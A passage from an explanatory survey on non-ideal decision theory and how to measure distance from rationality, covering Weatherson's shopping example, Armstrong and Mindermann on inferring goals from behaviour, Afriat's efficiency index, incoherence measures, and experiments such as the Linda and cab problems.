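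The objection is weaker for computer programs, because their designers can measure time and memory directly. They still have to decide how much a second of delay matters.

### Choosing a can of chickpeas

Weatherson thinks people can act rationally without choosing the option that has the highest expected utility. In his example, David is shopping for chickpeas and takes the nearest undamaged can. Any other can within easy reach would have been just as reasonable. Standard theory allows several acceptable choices only if they tie exactly, and the cans almost certainly don't. One has a slightly more faded label, so it is very slightly more likely to be old. Finding the best can would take more effort than the difference is worth, so trying to maximise expected utility would predictably leave David worse off.

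Weatherson's solution is for David to use a simplified model of the supermarket in which every undamaged can is safe. David knows this isn't strictly true, but he can do almost nothing about the remaining risk. Eggs cost the same as the chickpeas, but he can check them for cracks by lifting the lid of the carton. If one carton in fifty contains a cracked egg and would waste his $5, lifting the lid saves him ten cents on average for a second's effort, so the eggs are worth inspecting even though the chickpeas are not. The decision depends on how the risk compares with the effort of checking.

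An expected utility theorist could accept all this and say that David does maximise, since grabbing the nearest can is the best method of choosing once the effort of choosing is counted. Weatherson also wants a standard that is broadly about doing as well as possible. The disagreement is over whether to apply that standard to the cans or to David's method of choosing between them.

The regress could still return if David has to work out which method is best. Weatherson answers that David only has to use a method that solves F(P), not calculate that it does. Another economist, Miles Kimball, suggested that a shopper might spend one afternoon deciding how carefully to shop in future. Weatherson thinks the afternoon could be better spent, and that David is rational if he does what he would have decided to do that afternoon. But David must do this through habits that reliably lead to the right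 amount of care, not by pure luck.

Weatherson argues that stopping at F(P) isn't arbitrary, using Conlisk's story about Martian economists, whose imaginary agents know every observable fact but can't always work out what follows from it. If a human economist suggested that agents might also lack information, the Martians could raise a similar regress. Such an agent may not know exactly what information it has, so it would have to allow for that too, and so on. Human economists would answer that the agent should maximise expected utility given the information it actually has, whether or not it knows what that is. Weatherson gives the same answer for agents with limited computing power.

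The comparison shows that anyone who thinks the regress rules out counting the cost of thinking must explain why a similar regress doesn't rule out ordinary expected utility theory. But it supports only a criterion, as did Isaacs and Levinstein's argument about Jane. If David is wondering whether to read the small print on an unfamiliar product, Weatherson's standard implies that he should read it if a well-adapted shopper would, but David may have no idea what such a shopper would do.

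## Why distance from the ideal is hard to measure

No real person or program meets any of these standards perfectly, so it would be useful to know how far each one falls short. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) describes two ways to assess a set of decisions. One is to compare them with a key of correct choices, as a teacher marks a test. The other is to check whether they are consistent with one another, which requires no key.

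### An answer key or a consistency check

Answer keys are hard to get. Helzner's study of decisions about insurance claims had no list of right answers. Having experts write one would have been expensive, and different experts would have produced different lists. Outcomes are easier to record, but they reflect luck as well as judgement. For example, judging by outcomes would count the commuter who left the umbrella at home as right if the day was dry.

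An answer key also reflects the beliefs and values of whoever wrote it. If the key for a menu is the set of dishes that dieticians label healthy, a diner who understands the risks and still prefers cheesecake gets a low mark, even though they haven't contradicted themselves. Someone else can agree with the key on every dish and still make choices elsewhere that contradict each other.

A consistency check has the opposite weakness, since passing it guarantees very little. The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that a system that satisfies every axiom acts on some prior and some utility function, but "both could be terrible". Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, adds that conspiracy theorists can be just as coherent as people with an excellent forecasting record. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the moon landings were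 faked and 0.01 that they weren't is safe from any Dutch book on the question. The same is true of aims, since a poisoner who always picks the most effective poison for the money may have perfectly consistent preferences.

Even when choices clearly fail a consistency check, it may be unclear which requirement the chooser broke. Most theorists think the usual Allais choices violate independence. But Helzner notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and explained the choices by dropping the assumption that any two options can be compared.

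### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Measuring how well someone pursues their goals requires knowing what the goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

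Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above a quarter, and otherwise leaves it at home. Here are four explanations:

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|
| A dry walk with free hands most, a soaking least | Takes the option with the highest expected utility |
| A soaking most, a dry walk with free hands least | Takes the option with the lowest expected utility |
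| To do exactly what they in fact do | Takes the option with the highest expected utility |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed rule |

All four predict the same action every morning, so watching for longer won't tell us which is right. The problem remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Yet the commuter who wants to stay dry never makes a mistake, while the one who wants to get wet makes the worst available choice every day.

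Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as Solomonoff did for predictions, does little to separate a commuter who wants to stay dry and chooses well from one who wants to get soaked and chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs turn the first commuter's program into the second's, so the programs are almost equally long.

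The odd explanations are also among the simplest. If a program describes a planner and a reward function, adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns it into a description of the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. "The commuter wants to do whatever they do" is only a few lines longer than that description.

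A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to separate the bias from the preference in each price. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length but don't prove it. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, because anyone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

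This matters to anyone building a machine meant to learn what people want and help them get it. Suppose an assistant must choose between two actions, and the person values one at 1 and the other at −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it picks one, it may end up 2 points below the best result, the largest possible shortfall. If it tosses a coin, its expected result is 1 point below the best. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that this is typical. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible one under some reward function.

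Still, people constantly guess one another's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. For example, anyone who sees a stranger slip on ice assumes the fall was an accident. An observer could also ask people what they want, but would have to assume that the answers were sincere and reliable. What people say about their values can change with the order of the questions.

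Goals can still be inferred despite the theorem, because most of the assumptions it requires are mild. Few people would dispute, for example, that commuters carry umbrellas to stay dry. Inferring a goal is harder when a strange goal and an ordinary mistake are both plausible explanations. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may misjudge the odds, or may think a week of daydreaming about winning is worth $2.

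A similar ambiguity affects the strength of preferences. Helzner uses a standard model in which the chance of taking the better of two options is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × difference in expected utility)).

The number α measures how sensitive the agent is to expected utility. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows the agent comes closer to always taking the better option. Taking the umbrella was better by 4 points, so a commuter with an α of 0.25 takes it about 73% of the time. But if the commuter cared half as much about the outcomes, the difference would be 2 points, and an α of 0.5 would produce the same 73%. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. Helzner avoids this problem by fixing the scale of the utilities in advance, so that α measures sensitivity relative to that scale.

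### Redescribing the outcomes

A theorist can make almost any choices look consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail. The job candidate in the dean's office preferred contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose we count "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, and do the same for B and C. There are now six outcomes instead of three:

| Choice | Outcome taken | Outcome refused |
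|---|---|---|
| A or B | A instead of B: utility 1 | B instead of A: utility 0 |
| B or C | B instead of C: utility 1 | C instead of B: utility 0 |
| A or C | C instead of A: utility 1 | A instead of C: utility 0 |

The cycle disappears because no outcome appears in more than one choice, so the candidate now maximises utility perfectly. As with the commuter who wants to do exactly what they do, the theorist gives a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

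Some redescriptions are reasonable. Suppose a guest takes the small slice of cake when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, the guest's choices contradict each other. But if the guest dislikes taking the largest slice in front of other people, both choices make sense. This explanation also predicts that the guest would take the large slice when alone in the kitchen. The redescription of the job candidate's contracts predicts nothing, because any new choice would involve new outcomes whose utilities nobody could know beforehand.

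*Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) discusses gamblers who would rather gamble for a prize than simply receive it, because they enjoy the thrill. A theorist could say that a prize won in a gamble is a different outcome from the same prize received for certain. Neth worries that distinguishing outcomes this way could make the norms of decision theory trivial.

Gustafsson's rule treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This would prevent the worst abuses, but an assessor who applies the rule must know what is rational to care about before testing whether someone is rational. The consistency check was attractive because it required no prior knowledge of the right answers, and this rule requires some.

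### The credences of someone with irrational preferences

An assessor who wants to know whether a choice maximised expected utility also needs the chooser's credences. Ramsey's method was to infer them from bets. Find a best, a middling and a worst outcome, *b*, *m* and *w*, such that the person is indifferent between getting *m* for certain and a bet that gives *b* if some event E happens and *w* if it doesn't. Then

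P(E) = (*u*(*m*) − *u*(*w*)) / (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)).

Ramsey's formula assumes that the person maximises expected utility. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain but, like Buchak's cautious agent, values a 50% chance of an improvement at only a quarter of the full improvement. If *b* has a utility of 100 and *w* has a utility of 0, a bet that pays *b* if it rains and *w* if it doesn't is worth 25 to this person, so the formula gives a credence of 0.25 in rain. It also gives 0.25 for no rain. Because the two add up to 0.5 instead of 1, an assessor would conclude that the person's beliefs were incoherent, when only their attitude to risk was unusual.

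Neth points out that the theorems of Ramsey and Savage assign credences only to agents whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. Taken strictly, the standard theory therefore implies that someone with a single irrational preference has no credences. The advice to maximise expected utility is then useless, because only people who already do so could follow it.

Neth's solution starts from comparisons of likelihood. The cautious person is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 if it doesn't, so they must think the two equally likely, which makes their credence in each 0.5. For other events, an assessor can compare bets on the event with bets on numbered tickets, as in Savage's method.

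Neth proves, from much weaker assumptions than Savage's, that this procedure yields exactly one set of coherent credences. The person may make the Allais choices, or have no preference between most options. They may even choose a gamble when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize. But they must be able to rank all the simple bets in the comparisons, and must not prefer a gamble on a prize to the prize itself.

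These conditions still exclude some people. Thrill-seeking gamblers fail the last one, and people who make the usual Ellsberg choices don't rank bets in a way that fits any single set of probabilities. A Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes may have many beliefs, but no bet would reveal them. The method also can't measure how incoherent someone's beliefs are, because any credences it returns are coherent. Measuring incoherence usually requires asking people to state their credences as numbers.

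### Putting a number on incoherence

Counting contradictions is the simplest measure, but it treats someone whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.01 the same as someone whose credences add up to 1.8, and the count tends to rise as the assessor asks more questions. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares three other approaches: looking for parts of a person's credences that are coherent by themselves, calculating how much the person could lose to a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss), and finding the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

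Konek illustrates the Dutch book measure with Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. A bookmaker can pay him 40 cents in total for two tickets, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, and make a certain profit of 60 cents. The bookmaker could make $600 by buying a thousand of each, but Joshua would be no more incoherent. The usual remedy is to divide the profit by the total stakes. With one ticket of each kind, the stakes are $2, so Joshua scores 0.3. The commuter with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores only 0.1.

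With more claims, the bookmaker has to work out the best combination of bets. Andrews writes the measure as

L = max over *b* of (min over *s* of Σ *bᵢ* × (*vᵢ*(*s*) − P(*Eᵢ*))), where the sizes of the bets add up to at most 1.

Here *bᵢ* is the size of the bet on claim *Eᵢ*, which is negative if the bookmaker sells the ticket instead of buying it, and *vᵢ*(*s*) is 1 if the claim is true in state *s* and 0 if it is false. For each combination of bets, the formula finds the bookmaker's profit in the worst state. It then takes the highest of these profits, which is 0 exactly when the credences are coherent.

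The distance measure gives Joshua a different number. His nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and the squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. This is also how much accuracy he gives up, because moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce his Brier penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 whichever way the coin landed.

### Afriat's index

For preferences, the usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat introduced for consumers in 1973. Suppose someone buys fruit on two days:

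| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What the buyer takes | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

On Monday, the buyer could have bought Tuesday's basket and $1 worth of extra fruit, so they seem to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday, they seem to prefer Tuesday's basket for the same reason. No utility function fits both choices if more fruit is always better.

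Afriat proposed measuring how much we have to relax the test before the contradiction goes away. We count a basket as one the buyer turned down only if it would have cost no more than some fraction *e* of what they spent. At *e* = 0.9, the limit is $4.50, so both $4 baskets count and the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.79, the limit is $3.95, so neither basket counts and the contradiction is gone. It disappears once *e* falls below 4/5, so the index is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent buyer.

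Researchers often take a score of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wastes up to 20% of their money. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), for example, describes the missing fraction as money left on the table. That seems to fit here, because the buyer could have had the same two baskets for $8 instead of $10 by buying each on the other's day.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, shows that the match is a coincidence. In a scaled-up version of his example, a buyer takes 4 apples and 8 pears on a day when apples cost 50 cents and pears cost $1. On another day the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes 10 apples. Each basket costs $10. At the other day's prices, the mixed basket would have cost $8 and the 10 apples $5. The choices contradict each other only when both comparisons count, so the contradiction disappears once *e* is below 0.8, and the index is again 0.8.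 But buying each basket on the other day would have saved $7 of the $20 spent, or 35%.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example that fits the claim about waste even less well. A buyer takes one apple and one pear on a day when each costs $1, and two of each on a day when each costs $2. They spend $10 in total and could have spent $8 by swapping the two days' purchases, just like the buyer who scored 0.8, but this buyer scores 1. They may have been preparing a feast on the expensive day, so buying more fruit then needn't have been a mistake.

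Polisson and Quah defend the index by stating more carefully what it means. A score of 0.8 implies that, whatever well-behaved utility function the buyer has, they could have done equally well for about 20% less on at least one purchase. There is also some utility function under which they never overspent by materially more than that. Echenique accepts this interpretation and recommends that other researchers adopt it. This claim is much weaker than saying that the buyer wastes 20% of their income, because they may have overspent only once.

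The index can also miss an inconsistency completely. Suppose someone buys 1 apple and 3 pears when each fruit costs $1, then buys 3 apples and 1 pear when apples cost $2 and pears still cost $1. Both baskets cost $4 at the first prices, so the buyer seems to like the one with more pears at least as much. But at the second prices, they paid $7 for the basket with more apples when the other cost only $5. These choices contradict each other, but any *e* below 1 removes the comparison between the two $4 baskets, so the index is 1. Andrews shows that random prices make such exact ties almost impossible. He also considers indices based on how much money a money pump could extract. These are above zero whenever there is a contradiction, but can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

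### Two buyers, two rankings

Two reasonable measures can disagree about which of two people is more consistent. Suppose Ann and Ben each buy fruit on ten days, five with Monday's prices and five with Tuesday's. Ben buys the same baskets as before, 1 apple and 2 pears at Monday's prices and 2 apples and 1 pear at Tuesday's. Ann spends $10 a day and buys only apples, except on one day with Monday's prices, when she buys 5 pears.

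On the day Ann bought pears, she could have bought 5 apples for $5. On Tuesday, she paid $10 for 5 apples when she could have bought 5 pears for $5. These two choices contradict each other unless *e* is below a half.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Purchases to ignore before the rest are consistent | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Smallest possible share of total spending wasted | 5% | 10% |

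Ben is more consistent than Ann by Afriat's index, but less consistent by the other two measures. The percentages in the last row use the utility function under which each buyer overspends the least. Ann overspends by $5 out of $100, all on the day she bought pears, and Ben overspends by $5 out of $50, $1 on each of five days. The rankings differ because Afriat's index depends only on the worst purchase. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) contrasts this index with a measure that adds up inefficiency over every purchase.

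Echenique describes a similar pair of buyers who each switch between two sets of preferences. One uses the same set for nine purchases out of ten, while the other alternates with every purchase, and both score 0.8.

Whether Ann or Ben is closer to the ideal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A shopkeeper could predict tomorrow's sale more accurately for Ann, who nearly always buys apples. If the purchases were pension plans, one very bad choice might matter more than several slightly bad ones. Different measures do sometimes agree, as in *Ever since Ellsberg*, where Afriat's index and a measure based on distance led to broadly the same conclusions.

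### Where the scale begins and ends

Scores of this kind also depend on what counts as 0% and what counts as 100%. Suppose a commuter takes the umbrella on three mornings out of four, chosen at random, when the chance of rain is always 30%. With the utilities from the original example, they average (0.75 × 74) + (0.25 × 70) = 73. That number becomes a percentage only when we choose two endpoints:

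| 0% means | 100% means | The commuter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always doing the wrong thing for the weather (56) | Making the best use of the forecast (74) | 94% |
| Tossing a coin (72) | Making the best use of the forecast (74) | 50% |
| Tossing a coin (72) | Having a perfect rain radar (88) | 6% |

For human life as a whole, the possible endpoints are much further apart. Suppose it takes twenty correct steps to reach a door, and someone moving at random has an even chance of getting each step right. They would reach the door about once in a million attempts, so a person who crosses the room without trouble is far better than chance at getting what they want. But an agent with unlimited reasoning ability could perhaps work out cures for many diseases from physics and published research. On a scale from random movement to that agent, even the most capable people would score barely above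 zero.

Echenique warns that a rise in Afriat's index from 0.5 to 0.55 may reflect a very different change in behaviour from an equal rise from 0.8 to 0.85. It is therefore meaningless to call one person "twice as rational" as another based on these scores.

### Perfect chess

Sometimes everyone agrees on what would make a choice ideal, but nobody knows which choice that is. Chess has fixed rules and a clear aim, yet nobody has worked out perfect play for the whole game. Computers have done so for positions with seven pieces or fewer, so in those positions an assessor can identify every move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

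Elo ratings give a rough idea of how uncertain the strength of perfect chess play is. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Suppose a decent player considers three sensible moves each turn and picks one at random. If perfect play leads to a draw, and at least one of the three moves always preserves it, the player has at least a 1 in 3⁴⁰ chance of drawing a forty-move game against a perfect opponent. The perfect player would then be rated at most about 7,750 points higher. If games last 64 moves, the limit rises to about 12,300. That increase is larger than the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

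Perfect play may not have a single rating. If chess is a draw, many weak-looking moves are probably still good enough to draw. A player who chose among them at random would never lose but might rarely beat a strong program, while one who chose the moves most likely to confuse the opponent would win more often. Neither would make a mistake in the strict sense, but their ratings could be far apart, by an amount that would depend on their opponents.

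### Whether a little more coherence helps

Nobody is perfectly coherent, but the philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that getting closer is still worthwhile, because incoherent credences can always be moved towards coherence in a way that is sure to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. If Joshua moves from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.35 and 0.35, halfway to his nearest coherent credences, his Brier penalty falls from 0.68 to 0.545 however the coin lands, and his scaled Dutch book loss falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

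Konek agrees with the general approach but thinks that Dutch book losses are the wrong measure of practical benefit. In his version of the example, Joshua knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, so he does better by moving towards 0.2 and 0.8. If he moves halfway, to 0.2 and 0.5, his Dutch book loss is also 0.15, but his expected Brier penalty, given the known chance, is 0.41, compared with 0.545 for the move towards 0.5 and 0.5.

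Moving towards the nearest coherent credences can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua must choose between two bets:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value at the real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Riskier bet | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

The riskier bet looks better to anyone whose credence in heads is below a third. Joshua chooses correctly if he uses his original credence of 0.2. Raising it toward 0.5 makes him harder to exploit, but once it passes a third, he wrongly takes the safer bet and loses 0.8 on average.

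Two measures also rank the following pair of agents in opposite orders. Someone with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails is slightly incoherent and has a scaled Dutch book loss of 0.003. Someone with credences of 0.5 in each is coherent and has no such loss. But the incoherent credences are closer to the real chances, so acting on them has at least as high an expected value in every choice between two bets on the coin, and sometimes a higher one.

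Konek would instead judge credences by how far the choices they recommend fall short of the best available, averaged over the decisions the person expects to face or cares about. For a claim and its negation, he proves that some move towards coherence is certain to improve both this score and accuracy, as long as the two ways of scoring are similar enough. The guarantee can fail if they aren't, and he doesn't try to show that they generally are. The result gives people a reason to become more coherent, but only in the right direction, and Joshua needed to know the coin's real chances to find the best direction.

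Learning can also undo the progress. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent, depending on what it happens to observe. For example, suppose a commuter has these credences before looking at the sky:

| | Dark clouds | No dark clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| No rain | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Credence in the column as a whole | 0.38 | 0.70 |

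The commuter's only mistake is the credence of 0.70 in no dark clouds, which should be 0.62. If dark clouds appear, the commuter divides 0.24 and 0.14 by 0.38 and gets credences of about 0.63 in rain and 0.37 in no rain, which are coherent. If no dark clouds appear, the commuter divides 0.06 and 0.56 by 0.70 and gets about 0.09 and 0.80, which add up to only 0.89. The scaled Dutch book loss was 0.04 before the commuter looked. It falls to zero if there are dark clouds and rises to about 0.06 if there aren't, although the commuter follows the same rule in both cases.

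## How far people fall short: tests and disputes

Psychologists often test people for contradictions, because these are mistakes whatever a person wants. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published what became the best-known example. They described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

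Suppose someone has a credence of 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.15 that she is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker can sell them a ticket for 15 cents that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and buy one from them for 5 cents that pays $1 if she is a bank teller. Whenever the first ticket pays, the second does too, so the bookmaker makes at least 10 cents.

Tversky and Kahneman also tried to eliminate the error. When they spelled out that the first option covered Linda "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still chose the second. When they asked people which option they would rather bet $10 on, 56% chose the second. They showed another group an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller to the one that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

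Another of their problems involves a base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness gets colours right 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that it was blue at about 80%. But in a hundred such accidents, the witness would correctly call 12 blue cabs blue and mistakenly call 17 green cabs blue, so the chance is 12/29, or about 41%.

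People use some base rates. When Tversky and Kahneman made the two fleets equal in size but had green cabs cause 85% of the accidents, the typical answer fell to 60%. The arithmetic is the same, but the base rate now seems to be evidence of how well each fleet's drivers drive.

### Choices under risk, forty years later

In a 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky looked for contradictions in people's preferences. In one pair of questions, 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the independence axiom the answers should match, as they should in the Allais choices. Kahneman and Tversky explained such results with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give small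 probabilities too much weight.

The original 1979 study of prospect theory had small samples, with between 64 and 141 people per question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, updating only the sums of money. One of the 17 had produced no clear preference in 1979. On 15 of the other 16, the new participants leaned the same way as those in 1979. Of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, 12 replicated. However, 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

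The contrast that failed tested the "reflection effect", a tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses. The new participants split almost evenly between the 20% and 25% chances of winning, and again when the prizes became losses, so the group had no clear preference to reverse. The reflection effect was also the only one of six effects that didn't appear consistently in every country.

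Ruggeri and colleagues calculate that prospect theory fits 91% of the patterns of choice, compared with about 44% for expected utility theory. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because prospect theory can also fit any pattern that expected utility theory fits. The Allais choices, for example, have four possible patterns of answers. Two fit both theories and a third fits only prospect theory, so someone who tossed a coin for every answer would fit prospect theory 75% of the time. A fairer figure is the 47% of patterns that fit only prospect theory, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

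Results for a whole group can also be a poor guide to its members. In a related study, Millroth and colleagues tested for nine choice patterns that only prospect theory could explain. People most often showed two of them, and nobody showed all nine. In the study by Ruggeri and colleagues, the most common number was five out of thirteen. *Replications will not help* objects that repeating a result doesn't explain it, and that prospect theory can't account for the differences between individuals. Someone like Buchak, who thinks the common Allais choices can be rational, could also accept all these results without concluding that people are irrational. The usual answer about Linda is much harder to defend in that way.

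### Consistency and wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested consistency with real money. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a red account and a blue one. The exchange rate varied at random from round to round, so in one round each point given up in red might add two points in blue. At the end, a computer picked one round and, with equal probability, one of its two accounts, and participants received 25 euro cents for every point in it. A cautious person who always put the same number of points in both accounts would be consistent, and so would a bold person who always put everything in the account with the better exchange rate.

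A 2013 working paper reports an average score of 0.881 on Afriat's index among 1,182 Dutch adults, where 1 is perfect consistency. In an earlier laboratory version of the experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points below younger ones.

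But someone who always puts everything in red gets a perfect score, even when the same budget buys 50 points in red or 100 in blue. Because each account has an even chance of paying, they are choosing a 50% chance of 50 points over a 50% chance of 100. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with red and blue swapped, and scored the two sets together, which lowered the average score to 0.733.

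They then compared the original scores with household wealth. For each of the 517 households in their main sample, they used the score of the person who handled the finances. Households where that score was one standard deviation higher had 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, age and other differences. Their other estimates ranged from 15% to 19%, and adjusting for past income as well barely changed the result. But the sample is small for this purpose, and the reported uncertainty implies a range of roughly 3% to 33%.

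The link doesn't prove that consistency makes people rich, since people with more money may get more practice at dividing it up. There is better evidence that schooling can make people more consistent. In a randomised trial in Malawi, published in 2018, girls who received financial support to stay in secondary school later scored higher on tests of this kind than girls who didn't.

### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

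In 1981 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments can't show that people's underlying ability to reason is faulty. He thought that standards of reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, organised into a system. A theory of people's ability to reason must draw on the same intuitions, so in his view that ability can't fall short of the standards. He held that when people give an answer that experimenters count as wrong, they have made a slip, as a fluent speaker might garble a sentence, or they lack some special training, or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

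Cohen thought answers to the cab problem were judged by the wrong standard. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. The diseases are equally deadly, and nobody can safely take both treatments. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates B. Cohen said the patient should take the treatment for B, because what matters is how reliable the test is in their own case, not the hospital's overall success rate.

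For patients whose test indicates B, Cohen's advice is usually wrong. Of 1,000 patients tested, 950 have A and 50 have B. The test will indicate B for 190 of those with A and 40 of those with B. If all 230 follow Cohen's advice, 190 get the wrong treatment. A patient who knows nothing else about their own case has no reason to expect to be among the other 40.

No single wrong answer could refute Cohen's general argument, because he can always call it a slip. But people should disown a slip once they have thought about it, so it would count against him if they defended their errors. The 65% who preferred the bad argument about Linda are evidence of this kind. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in a 2022 experiment on choices under risk. They asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, had them choose between lotteries, and then pointed out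 any conflicts. Many people changed their choices to fit the axioms. This supports Cohen's view that people accept the standards, but it also shows that an experiment can detect when people fail to meet standards they accept.

Gigerenzer, who defends simple heuristics, has a more testable objection, which is that many errors come from how experimenters word the questions. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and people have more experience with counts than with probabilities of single events. He suggests asking how many of a hundred people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked about Linda in roughly this way in 1988, the error rate fell from 91% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a drop from 65% to 25% in a similar problem about heart attacks.

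Counts also help people take base rates into account. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, describe a virus that one person in 1,000 has. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without it. The most common guess is that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the virus, but the right answer is about 2%. Of 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive, and about 50 others test positive without having it, so about one positive result in 51 is correct. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found in 1996 that switching to counts raised the share of correct answers to a similar problem from 12% to 76%.

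If Gigerenzer is right, most of the errors should disappear once the wording is clear and the numbers are given as counts. The evidence is mixed. A 2017 review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined results from 35 articles and found that counts raised the share of correct answers to base-rate problems from about 4% to 24%, a large improvement that still left about three-quarters of the answers wrong. More than half of people also made the mistake about Linda when they were asked to bet, although that question didn't need the word "probable".

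Counts also leave people less to calculate. Someone told that there is one true positive and 50 false ones only has to add and divide, while someone told "one in 1,000" and "5%" has to work out the 50 first. So the improvement doesn't show that the original question was unfair, though it suggests that counts are a good way for doctors to explain test results.

Stanovich and West reply to both critics by pointing to differences between people. People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, which we wouldn't expect if errors were random slips. Stanovich and West also report that performance on many tasks in probability and scientific reasoning correlates with intelligence, at about 0.20 to 0.35. If experimenters were applying the wrong standard, we wouldn't expect better reasoners to agree with it more often.

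Such correlations are sometimes missing, which weakens their argument. When judging evidence, more intelligent students favour their own opinions roughly as much as other students do. Base-rate neglect, the Linda error and several other biases also have little connection with intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Stanovich and West conclude that intelligence doesn't protect people from these errors. But if a correlation supports the standard and a missing one shows that intelligent people are irrational too, neither result could count against the standard. They need to say in advance which tasks should show a correlation.

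A correlation isn't conclusive either, because able students may have just learned the textbook answer. The case against the usual answer about Linda is the same whoever gives that answer, since anyone can check that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Most other biases are easier to excuse. Lieder and Griffiths, for example, suggest that accepting some bias can be reasonable if it saves time and effort.

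### A test of rational thinking

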